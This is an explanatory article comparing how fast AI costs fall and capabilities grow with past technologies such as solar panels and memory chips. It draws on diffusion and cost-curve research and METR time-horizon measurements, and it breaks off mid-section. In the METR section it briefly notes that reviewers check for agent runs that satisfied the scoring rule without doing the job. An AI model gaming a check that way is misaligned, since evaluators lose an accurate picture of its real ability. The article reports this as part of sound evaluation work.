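# How fast AI improves and spreads compared with past technologies

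## What is being compared: improvement, replacement, adoption and learning

Economists have measured the pace of technological change since at least the 1950s, mostly by tracking the price, performance or number of users of a single technology, such as a kind of seed, electric power or the telephone, from year to year. Researchers now apply the same methods to artificial intelligence (AI) and compare the results with those for electricity, cars, radio, the internet, smartphones and medicines.

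A claim that AI moves faster than past technologies did can mean several things. AI systems might improve faster, gaining ability or falling in price at a higher yearly rate. Their makers might replace them faster, withdrawing one version and selling a substantially different one after a shorter interval. People might adopt AI sooner after its launch than they adopted radio. And businesses might reorganise their work around it sooner, which is harder to observe than first use and usually comes later. None of these speeds determines the others. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) draws a product's spread and its technical improvement as two separate curves, and criticises earlier adoption studies for treating the product as fixed while it spread. This omission is serious for AI, because the product people adopt in the third year may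 be far more capable than the one they adopted in the first.

Societies also learn about a technology while they use it. Doctors notice injuries, operators record failures, courts hear cases, and legislatures eventually write rules. This learning takes time, and it is most useful while the product is still on the market or its successors closely resemble it.

Most AI products that people now talk to run on a large language model, a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so researchers can give many models the same test. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so it can lose that status when a better one appears. Benchmarks mostly measure models, while user counts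 measure products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI has changed the model behind ChatGPT many times under the same name.

### Dates and intervals

The economist Joseph Schumpeter divided technological progress into invention, innovation (turning the invention into something people can buy) and diffusion (its spread among users). Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) still start from that division in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan applies it to AI, classing language models as invention and an AI code editor as innovation. In his account, diffusion begins with individuals who build simple apps and continues as people adapt what they do to the new tool.

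Comparing speeds requires finer dates than these. The six that matter most are the invention, the first mass-market product, the point when half the population uses it, the arrival of the next generation of the technology, the first solid evidence of harm, and the first binding rule. Each interval below runs between two events and has its own starting point.

| Interval | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
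|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag | someone invents the technology | it arrives in a given country |
| Time to majority use | the first mass-market product goes on sale | half the population uses it |
| Length of a product generation | a design goes on sale | a substantially different design replaces it |
| Time to evidence of harm | the product enters the market | evidence of a harm is strong enough to act on |
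| Legal lag | the technology comes into mass use | the first binding rules written for it take effect |

The events need not come in this order. A legislature can act before a product has many users, and some products never reach half the population.

The length of an adoption lag depends partly on the date chosen for the technology's invention. Fink and colleagues dated solar power to 1954, when Bell Labs made the silicon photovoltaic cell. They dated electric cars to a General Motors prototype of 1973, although electric cars were on the roads before 1900, and 4G mobile networks to 2009, when the first commercial service began in Norway. Some of the difference between the lags for solar power and 4G arises simply because solar power is dated from a laboratory invention and 4G from when customers could already buy it. The problem is acute for AI, which could be dated from the research of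 the 1950s or from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. Take something that stands at 100 and grows by 41 percent a year. After one year it stands at 141 and after two at 199, so its doubling time is about two years. In general,

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where g is the yearly growth written as a fraction (here 0.41) and ln is the natural logarithm. For a falling price the matching term is halving time: a service that costs $100 and halves in price every year costs $12.50 after three years.

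Doubling times that look fairly close produce very different amounts of growth. Over six years, a quantity that doubles every two years goes through three doublings and grows by a factor of 8, while one that doubles every six months goes through twelve and grows by a factor of 4,096.

Even with good data, which technology looks faster can depend on how growth is measured. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) points out that levels, logarithms and growth rates imply different notions of speed. Suppose one service goes from 1 million to 2 million users in a year while another goes from 100 million to 150 million. The smaller service grew twice as fast in percentage terms, but the larger one added fifty times as many users. Both comparisons are correct, so a writer who wants AI to look fast or slow can usually choose a measure that supports that view.

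### The S-shaped adoption curve

A share of a population cannot grow exponentially for long, because it cannot pass 100 percent. In many past cases it rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared a ceiling, and drew a stretched letter S. The usual formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

share = L / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is time in years and e is the constant, about 2.718. Comin and Mestieri (2013) explain the three parameters in *Technology Diffusion*. L is the ceiling, the share the technology reaches in the long run. The number b sets the speed, and a larger b makes the curve steeper. The number a shifts the curve earlier or later without changing its shape. The curve is steepest at t = −a/b, where the share is half of L.

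With invented values of L = 80 percent, a = −5 and b = 0.5, the share of the population using the product is about 0.5 percent in year 0, 6 percent in year 5, 40 percent in year 10 and 74 percent in year 15. The curve reaches its midpoint in year 10, at half of the 80 percent ceiling, but half the population uses the product only around year 11. If the ceiling were 45 percent, the product would never reach half the population, however quickly it spread among the people who wanted it.

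Logistic growth is nearly exponential at first. Its yearly growth rate equals b multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled. At the start nearly all of the ceiling is unfilled, so the share grows at a steady rate of roughly b and doubles every 0.693/b years (about 1.4 years in the example). The growth rate then falls as the share approaches the ceiling.

The standard example is the spread of hybrid seed corn in the United States. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to its use by state and district, summarizing each area with three numbers. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, described these as origin, slope and ceiling. Origins differed widely, with parts of Iowa planting 10 percent of their corn land with hybrid seed in 1936 and parts of Alabama reaching that level only after 1948. An area with a slope of 1 takes four years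 to go from 12 to 88 percent, and an area with a slope of 0.5 takes eight. In the dry western parts of Nebraska and Kansas, where hybrid seed often was not profitable, the ceiling was roughly 30 to 60 percent. An area that started late could still adopt quickly once it began. The South started late because breeders had to develop suitable hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s.

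The reason for the curve's shape is less settled. In one family of explanations, adoption spreads like an infection, as people learn about the product from those who already have it. Another assumes that everyone is well informed but that costs and benefits differ between buyers, so some find the product worthwhile years before others do. Both produce an S-curve, so we can't tell from a good fit which process was at work. Tankwa therefore treats S-curves as empirical regularities and warns against reading them as causes or laws.

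S-curves are also hard to fit reliably when only the early part is visible. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, finds that standard fitting methods underestimate the ceiling, and that this bias can persist even after 30 percent of the curve has passed. The logistic curve's symmetry is also a simplification. Wagenvoort's preferred curve for past technologies is slightly asymmetric and is steepest at about 46 percent of the ceiling instead of the logistic's 50 percent, though the difference hardly matters for most purposes.

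Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues are more hopeful about forecasting in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026). Using this lopsided curve and data on 120 mature technologies, they make central forecasts that are typically within a factor of two of the actual value, even when they start from only 5 percent of the way up the curve. But mature technologies have already completed their curves, so the result doesn't show whether a young technology will complete its own or stall.

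### Adoption share and intensity of use

Everything so far concerns adoption share, the percentage of a population that uses a technology at all. Intensity of use is how much those adopters use it. Comin and Mestieri use bank cards to distinguish the two. Card transactions per person equal the share of people who hold a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per holder. If 60 percent of people hold a card and each holder uses it 50 times a year, there are 30 transactions per person. If 66 percent later hold one and each uses it 200 times a year, there are 132. The adoption share has risen by a tenth, while transactions per person have more than quadrupled.

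Surveys that ask only whether people or companies use a technology don't measure how much they use it. A company counts as an adopter whether one employee has the technology or all of them do. A person who asks a chatbot one question a month and a programmer who has AI agents running all day each count as one user.

Hybrid corn shows how easily adoption gets mixed up with intensity of use. Iowa farmers who tried the new seed planted it on only a small part of their land the first time, so the percentage of farmers who had tried it ran ahead of the percentage of land planted with it. The famous curves show the percentage of land, so they partly reflect how much each farmer used the seed, and they rise later than a curve of the percentage of farmers would.

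The logistic curve often fits poorly when the measure includes how intensively a technology is used. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, lists this as its first finding. Comin and Mestieri report that the logistic failed to describe 53 percent of 3,921 technology-country pairs. About half of these failures occurred because the ceiling kept rising. An adoption share cannot exceed 100 percent, but the number of card payments, flights or computers per person has no such limit. A flattened adoption curve is therefore not evidence that use has stopped growing.

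Economists sometimes express differences in how intensively countries use a technology as years of lag, because technologies are measured in different units, such as kilowatt-hours and card payments. In 1990, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, so its usage lag was 41 years. Electricity had reached Uruguay long before 1990, so a measure of arrival alone would have missed this gap.

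### General-purpose technologies

Some technologies do one job and others turn up everywhere. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) defines a general-purpose technology as one that is widely used, keeps improving, and enables innovation in the sectors that use it. Its examples include steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet. (Economists shorten the term to GPT. The same letters in OpenAI's product names stand for "generative pre-trained transformer", a type of language model.)

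The third part of the definition takes the longest to appear. A general-purpose technology delivers its full benefits only after other people have built things around it, as the car needed roads, filling stations and repair shops. A general-purpose technology also has no single adoption curve. Electric light, factory motors and refrigerators each spread at their own pace, and "the adoption of electricity" can mean any of them. Comparing AI with the refrigerator therefore compares many uses with one appliance. Electricity is a closer match, provided that the same kind of use is counted for both.

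### Generations passed before evidence arrives

The speed at which products change and the speed at which institutions learn meet in one ratio:

generations passed before evidence arrives = time to evidence of harm / length of a product generation

Suppose evidence of a harm takes 6 years to accumulate. If the maker sells each design for 12 years, the ratio of the first to the second is 6/12, or 0.5. The evidence arrives halfway through the design's life, and a regulator can still order changes to the product that caused the harm. If the maker replaces the design every 6 months, the ratio is 6/0.5, or 12. When the evidence arrives, the product it describes was replaced years ago and people are using its twelfth successor. These numbers are invented, but carmakers do keep a design for years, while AI companies release new models within months.

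Old evidence can still be useful when the ratio is high. A study of the original applies to the latest generation if all twelve successors share the feature that caused the harm, but not if that feature disappeared in the second generation. Later generations may also have brought new hazards that nobody has yet had six years to find. Because the ratio counts generations without measuring how much they differ, it needs to be paired with a measure of improvement. It also depends on what counts as a generation. Counting every minor update would inflate the ratio, so the definition requires a substantially different design.

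The top of the fraction also depends on adoption. If a fault injures one user in 100,000 each year, a product with 200,000 users causes two injuries a year, and quite possibly nobody connects them. With 200 million users, it causes 2,000. Fast adoption can therefore shorten the time to evidence, but it also exposes many more people before anyone knows about the harm. It shortens that time much less when the harm develops slowly in each person. If an illness takes twenty years to appear, extra users in the first year will not bring the evidence forward by much.

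## How fast costs fell for past technologies and how fast they fall for AI

Cost per unit is the measure of improvement that works for the widest range of technologies. The unit can be a watt of solar capacity, a bit of computer memory or, for AI, a set of test questions answered to a given standard. Researchers have collected records of cost per unit over time, called performance curves, for dozens of technologies. Where costs fell, they mostly fell by a roughly steady percentage each year. AI prices have fallen too, but estimates of how fast range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year.

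### Cost against time and cost against production

Gordon Moore, who went on to run the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The general form of Moore's law extends the idea to the unit cost of any technology:

cost = B e^(−mt)

Here t is time in years, B is the cost at the start and m is the rate of decline. With m = 0.10, cost falls by 9.5 percent a year and halves every 6.9 years. Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule for aircraft in 1936, one that ties cost to experience:

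cost = B x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production, meaning every unit anyone has made so far. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so w = 0.32 means a cut of about 20 percent per doubling.

If Moore's law holds, solar panels get cheaper as time passes, and a government that wants cheap ones can wait. Under Wright's law, they get cheaper as factories make more of them, so somebody has to buy the early panels while they are still expensive.

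Moore's and Wright's formulas are hard to tell apart in data because, as Sahal pointed out, they are equivalent when cumulative production x grows exponentially. If x = A e^(gt), solving for t and substituting into Moore's formula gives a cost proportional to x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with w = m/g. For example, if a product's cost falls by 10 percent a year while its cumulative production grows by 30 percent a year, then m = 0.105, g = 0.262 and w = 0.40, so each doubling of cumulative production comes with a 24 percent fall in cost. Both formulas fit this product perfectly, and their forecasts would differ only if production stopped growing at a steady rate.

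Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six candidate laws on 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors, with records of 10 to 39 years. The six were Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year delay, Goddard's law (in which cost depends on how much the industry makes each year, so all savings come from scale), and two hybrids, one combining Wright's law with Moore's and the other combining Wright's with Goddard's. The researchers used hindcasting, in which they picked a past year, fitted each law to the data before it, and compared the law's forecasts of later costs with the actual costs. They repeated this for the other years in each record.

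Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, as Sahal's argument requires. The hybrid of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so erratic that it was dropped from the comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

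Errors grew with the forecasting horizon. The square root of the error, measured in logarithms, rose by about 0.025 for each extra year. For example, Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Later work has not strongly favored either law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when a forecast from Moore's law is wrong, the forecast from Wright's law is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of military goods in the Second World War, which found that growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally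 to falling costs.

### Forecasting from a short record

Forecasts of AI prices must rely on only a few years of data. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) calculates how much less accurate a forecast is when the price record is short. It models the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year's value is the previous year's value plus a fixed amount (the drift) and a random shock. If a shortage pushes up the price of solar panels this year, the forecast for every later year rises too. A fitted trend line, by contrast, assumes that the price will return to the line.

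They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they dropped included crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. Their findings therefore concern technologies already known to have improved, whereas someone forecasting a new technology doesn't yet know whether its costs will fall.

For a forecast h years ahead that uses n past yearly changes, the expected squared error is

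((n − 1) / (n − 3)) × (h + h²/n)

in units of the technology's own yearly volatility squared. The h inside the bracket comes from future shocks piling up, and no amount of past data removes it. The h²/n comes from having misjudged the drift, and it dominates when the record is short and the horizon long.

The cost of memory chips had a yearly volatility of 0.38 in logarithms. At that volatility, a forecast five years ahead is typically off by a factor of about 5.5 in either direction if it is based on five past changes, and by about 2.6 if it is based on 33. Real errors are somewhat larger because good years tend to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond observed squared errors about twice as large as the formula behind these estimates gives.

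The formula has no finite answer for three or fewer yearly changes, so it gives none for the best AI price data described below, which cover only 19 months. Sampling prices weekly instead of yearly doesn't solve this, because the estimated drift depends only on the first price, the last price and the time between them. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies with faster-falling costs had more volatile costs, so AI prices probably swing more widely than memory prices did.

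Forecasts can still be useful when the record is long. From 33 years of data on solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5 percent chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### Rates for past technologies

In Farmer and Lafond's records, the cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by about 57 percent a year over 13 years of data. The cost of hard disk storage fell by about 44 percent a year, transistors by 39 percent, memory chips by 36 percent, solar panels by 10 percent and geothermal electricity by 5 percent. The cost of coal, adjusted for inflation, has had no long-run trend in 150 years, and nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive.

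The measured rate also depends on the starting date. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 (in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013, a fall of nearly 13 percent a year. Measured from 1980, the fall is 10 percent a year. The unit matters too, because television sets have improved over the decades while a kilowatt-hour has stayed the same. Farmer and Lafond did not adjust their series for better pictures, so their figures understate the improvement where quality rose.

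Improvement rates have been measured for only a few dozen technologies, so Singh and colleagues predicted the rest. They sorted about 5 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 domains, each a group of inventions that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. They then measured how central each domain's patents are, meaning how many of the citation paths from earlier inventions to later ones pass through them. Earlier work on 30 technologies with measured rates had found that a similar measure of centrality correlates at 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate. Singh and colleagues used those 30 technologies to turn centrality into a predicted rate for every domain.

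Across 1,757 domains of technology, the average improvement rate is 19 percent a year. About 83 percent of domains improve by less than 25 percent a year, and more than 60 percent by less than 12.5 percent. Candles improve by 2.8 percent, drugs by about 7, electric motors by 9 and combustion engines by 14. Integrated chips, the subject of the original Moore's law, are what most people have in mind when they talk about exponential progress, and they were already unusual. They improve by 36.5 percent a year, and only 201 domains improve faster. The broader domain of semiconductor devices improves by 42.6 percent.

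The 20 fastest domains all involve software, and the management of computer networks is the fastest at 229 percent a year. These predictions are also the least secure, because hardly anyone has measured software performance over long periods, so there is little data to check the method against. The rate is an exponent in the equation that Singh and colleagues use, so 229 percent means a tenfold improvement each year, whereas an ordinary increase of 229 percent would be 3.3-fold. The difference is small for slow technologies.

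### The price of a fixed AI performance

Sellers of language models charge by the token, a piece of text often a little shorter than a word. The price per million tokens is a poor measure of cost on its own, because a token from a strong model is worth more than one from a weak model. The usual solution is to choose a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it at each date.

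The research institute Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 33 percent in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53 percent and cost $0.12. Based on a line fitted through the cheapest models over that period, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell by a factor of 40 a year. For other scores and benchmarks, the factor ranged from 9 to 900.

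The top of that range comes from price drops over very short intervals. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it scored 53 percent on a science test and cost $7.50 per million tokens. Seven months later, Phi 4 matched that score for $0.12. That 62-fold fall is equivalent to roughly a thousandfold fall per year, but the example doesn't cover a full year. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest drops are recent and may not persist. Phi 4 also matched GPT-4o on only one test, so a buyer who used GPT-4o for something else might not have been able to switch.

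A separate analysis, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, tracked the cost of whole tasks instead of tokens. In June 2023, GPT-4 reached a certain score on 19 unusual machine-learning problems for about 60 cents. An open model from Meta later reached the same score for about a seventh of a cent. If costs halve every two months, they fall 64-fold in a year.

The most careful estimates are lower. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark to get the cost of running the whole test. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025, kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time. That cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90 percent interval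 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 a year on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the estimate was 4.7, but with only 13 data points the interval ran from 0.7 to 32, which includes the possibility that the cost didn't fall.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch AI's. Newer models often use more tokens because they reason at length before answering, so the fall in price per token overstates the saving on a finished answer. Their data also leave out 2023, when prices may have dropped unusually fast, and cover nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. The rate of decline also depends on the required score. The price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of science scores and by a factor of 1.7 for the lowest.

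The best available score became more expensive even as any given score became cheaper. The cost of running the record-holding model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, though this estimate rests on only five to seven record-holders per benchmark. If a token becomes ten times cheaper to compute but the next small gain in score takes a hundred times as many tokens, for example, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. By late 2024 OpenAI was spending about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on a set of visual puzzles. When Gundlach and colleagues hold the cost of the test constant, about half of the apparent progress on science questions disappears, so benchmark records partly reflect a growing willingness to pay.

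### List prices, competition and technical gain

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) reports much slower declines. Du sorted models into three tiers and fitted a curve to the list prices in each. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. In the flagship tier, the fitted halving time was 3.59 years, but the curve explained only 3 percent of the variation in prices, so flagship prices had no clear steady trend.

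These numbers differ from the fixed-score estimates mostly because they track the price of a product tier, whose models improve over time, while the fixed-score estimates track the price of a given level of performance. In Du's example for the middle tier, the price per million input tokens fell from $30 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $10 for GPT-4 Turbo, $5 for GPT-4o, and $2 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. After two years, buyers paid one-fifteenth as much for a better model, but the drop in list price doesn't reflect the improvement.

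A second problem is that Du defined the tiers partly by price, with the economy tier below $0.50 per million tokens and flagships above $5. A model that becomes cheap enough moves down a tier and no longer lowers the average of the tier it left, so the method understates how much prices fell.

Du's own data support this reading. Du finds that cost at equal quality fell 99.3 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, or by a factor of about 6 a year, which agrees well with Gundlach and colleagues. The two studies' price estimates are therefore much closer than their headline numbers.

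A price can fall because the service costs less to provide or because sellers accept lower profit margins, and only the first is technical progress. Du finds that prices fell faster after May 2024, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4-level performance and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 per million tokens, and attributes the change to competition. DeepSeek's later reasoning model, R1, sold for 96 percent less than OpenAI's o1, which Du takes as evidence that o1's price had reflected market power. Yet Du also attributes almost all of the fall in cost to better software and model design. That estimate is a residual, which is what remains after subtracting measured inputs such as hardware, and a residual calculated from prices also includes the effect of shrinking profit margins.

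Gundlach and colleagues have a cleaner way of separating the two. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the computing. On science questions the price of a given score among open models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. Hardware became about 30 percent cheaper a year for the same performance, a factor of 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2 for better algorithms, and the gap between open models and the full sample adds another 1.15, which they put down to competition. So

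5.3 ≈ 3.2 × 1.43 × 1.15

On competition mathematics, the algorithmic part is nearly the same, at a factor of 3.3, but the gap between open models and the full sample is a factor of 2.5. Almost all of the difference between a 5-fold and a 12-fold yearly fall therefore comes from the part Gundlach and colleagues attribute to competition. This part is the least likely to continue at its past rate, because margins cannot shrink forever.

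### The computing needed for the same result

Researchers can also count the arithmetic operations a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Unlike prices, this count doesn't depend on profit margins. Most of this research covers training, the one-time computation that creates a model, while the prices above are for running it.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the main estimates of how fast AI's computing needs fall. In the best-known one, Ho and colleagues (2024) compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a gain of roughly 22,000 times over about a decade. Another estimate found that the computing needed for image recognition halved every 9 months (interval 4 to 25 months).

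Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could not find enough small inventions to explain a figure like 8.4 months as the kind of steady progress described by the general form of Moore's law. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. Most changes saved less than half the computing. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but applying all the changes at once gave a factor of only 7.9.

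They then trained models of different sizes and found that switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer became more valuable as models grew. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind today's language models. It needed about one-eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extrapolated to the amount of computing typical of notable models in 2023 (the largest used far more), the advantage reaches a factor of 352. A second change, a better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training text, adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale. In their reconstruction, these two changes account for 88 percent of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured in logarithms.

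They projected results from transformers with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to training runs many thousands of times larger. They report that the two changes keep the majority share when the key slope is varied by 25 percent either way, but the exact multipliers are much less certain. Data quality, which they did not test, may explain part of the remaining gap to 22,000.

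If these estimates are even roughly right, the yearly rate depends on how much computing developers use as well as on time. Developers increased the computing used to train notable models about fourfold a year, so the gain from the transformer kept rising long after its invention. For someone who trained only small models throughout, algorithms may have improved by only about 20 times in total, less than the 32 times that hardware improves in a decade of Moore's law. The rate also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern models gains about 63 percent a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing after an initial doubling compared with ordinary transformers.

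Sahal's difficulty arises here too. Time and the scale of training rose together, so we cannot tell from past efficiency gains what would happen if the scale stopped rising. Evidence from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggests that efficiency gains would slow considerably if spending on data centres levelled off. In Tadepalli's collection, leaving out the gains that depend on scale reduces the estimate of efficiency growth to about 9 percent a year, while the estimate from the prices of open models is a factor of 3.2.

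### The rates on one scale

The table gives each main estimate as a yearly factor F and a halving time of ln 2 / ln F years. In the two rows on performance, the last column gives the doubling time instead.

| What improves | Source | Factor per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geothermal electricity, cost | Farmer and Lafond | 1.05 | 14 years |
| Solar panels, cost | Farmer and Lafond | 1.11 | 6.9 years |
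| Average patent domain, predicted performance | Singh and colleagues | 1.21 | 3.6 years |
| Integrated chips, performance | Singh and colleagues | 1.44 | 1.9 years |
| Memory chips, cost | Farmer and Lafond | 1.57 | 1.5 years |
| Hard disks, cost | Farmer and Lafond | 1.79 | 1.2 years |
| DNA sequencing, cost | Farmer and Lafond | 2.3 | 10 months |
| AI list price, flagship tier (very poor fit) | Du | 1.21 | 3.6 years |
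| AI list price, middle tier | Du | 1.56 | 1.55 years |
| AI list price, economy tier | Du | 1.88 | 1.10 years |
| AI training computing, fixed performance | Ho and colleagues, in Tadepalli | 2.7 | 8.4 months |
| AI training computing, reconstructed | Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | 2.1 | 11 months |
| AI price, fixed software score (may be no fall) | Gundlach and colleagues (2026) | 4.7 | 5.4 months |
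| AI price, fixed science score | Gundlach and colleagues (2026) | 5.3 | 5.0 months |
| AI price, fixed mathematics score | Gundlach and colleagues (2026) | 11.7 | 3.4 months |
| AI price, slowest milestone | Epoch AI | 9 | 3.8 months |
| AI price, GPT-4's science score | Epoch AI | 40 | 2.3 months |
| AI price, fastest milestone | Epoch AI | 900 | 1.2 months |

AI list prices have fallen roughly as fast as computer hardware prices did in a decade of rapid decline. The price of a fixed benchmark score has fallen faster than the cost of any past technology that Farmer and Lafond measured. The fixed-score price is the fairer comparison with the older records, since dollars per bit of memory also hold constant what the buyer gets. The comparison is still loose because a bit is the same in every computer, while a benchmark score covers a small part of what people use a language model for, and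 developers can tune a cheap model to do well on a popular test.

The periods these rates cover differ even more than their units. The rates for memory chips and solar panels are averages over more than thirty years, while the rates in *The Price of Progress* cover 19 months. We can use Farmer and Lafond's model to check roughly whether an older technology could have briefly matched AI. Given DNA sequencing's average rate and volatility, its cost should have fallen fivefold in about one year out of six. For memory chips, this should almost never have happened. AI's recent pace is therefore extraordinary compared with long-run averages, but DNA sequencing could plausibly have matched it in single years.

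The cost of memory fell 36 percent a year over 37 years of data, or roughly ten-million-fold in total. The price of reaching a fixed AI score would have to keep falling by a factor of 5.3 a year for almost ten years to match that.

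## How fast AI models gain ability, and what the measures can show

Researchers mostly track how fast AI models gain ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete and by a score that combines many benchmarks. They use these substitutes because ability has no standard unit, and price records only track the cost of a fixed level of performance. Both measures have risen quickly since 2023, and most of the disagreement is about what the rise means.

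### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs to do the task. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, updates the web page as it tests new models.

METR begins by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools and a program that lets it act in steps, then attempts every task six times. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent satisfied the scoring rule without doing the job. Finally, METR fits a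 logistic curve in which success falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. With invented values of h = 2 hours and β = 1, the agent succeeds on 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent time horizon is therefore half an hour.

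The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, although people often take it for the time an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. When GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

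To get a growth rate, METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. In early 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the longest series uses their original values.

| Models included | Task set | Doubling time | Factor per year |
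|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Original | 196 days | 3.6 |
| From 2019 | 1.1, with original values before 2023 | 196 days | 3.6 |
| From 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 |
| From 2023 | 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 |
| From 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 |
| From 2024 | 1.1 | 89 days | 17 |

The estimated growth rate depends most on the starting date, but also on the choice of tasks. For models from 2023 on, the new task set raised the yearly growth factor from 4.6 to 6.9, because estimates for GPT-4 fell while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. A factor of 6.9 means doubling every 131 days. The interval around that estimate runs from 107 to 161 days, or a yearly factor between 4.8 and 10.6.

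Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough long tasks that the model fails, and the newest models fail few of the tasks it has. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Measurements below 16 hours also have large uncertainty. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 5.3 hours, with an interval from 2.8 to 12. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 was wider still. Speaking about that range in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, Joel Becker of METR said that the staff were "increasingly nervous" about the measurements they were publishing.

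As of May 2026, METR had no time horizon for some prominent recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Each evaluation takes at least a week or two and METR has limited staff, so the lack of a time horizon doesn't indicate how capable a model is.

METR extended its tests in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

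### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the test for acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares models that may never have taken the same tests. It relies on a method from educational testing, in which the chance that a model answers a question correctly depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

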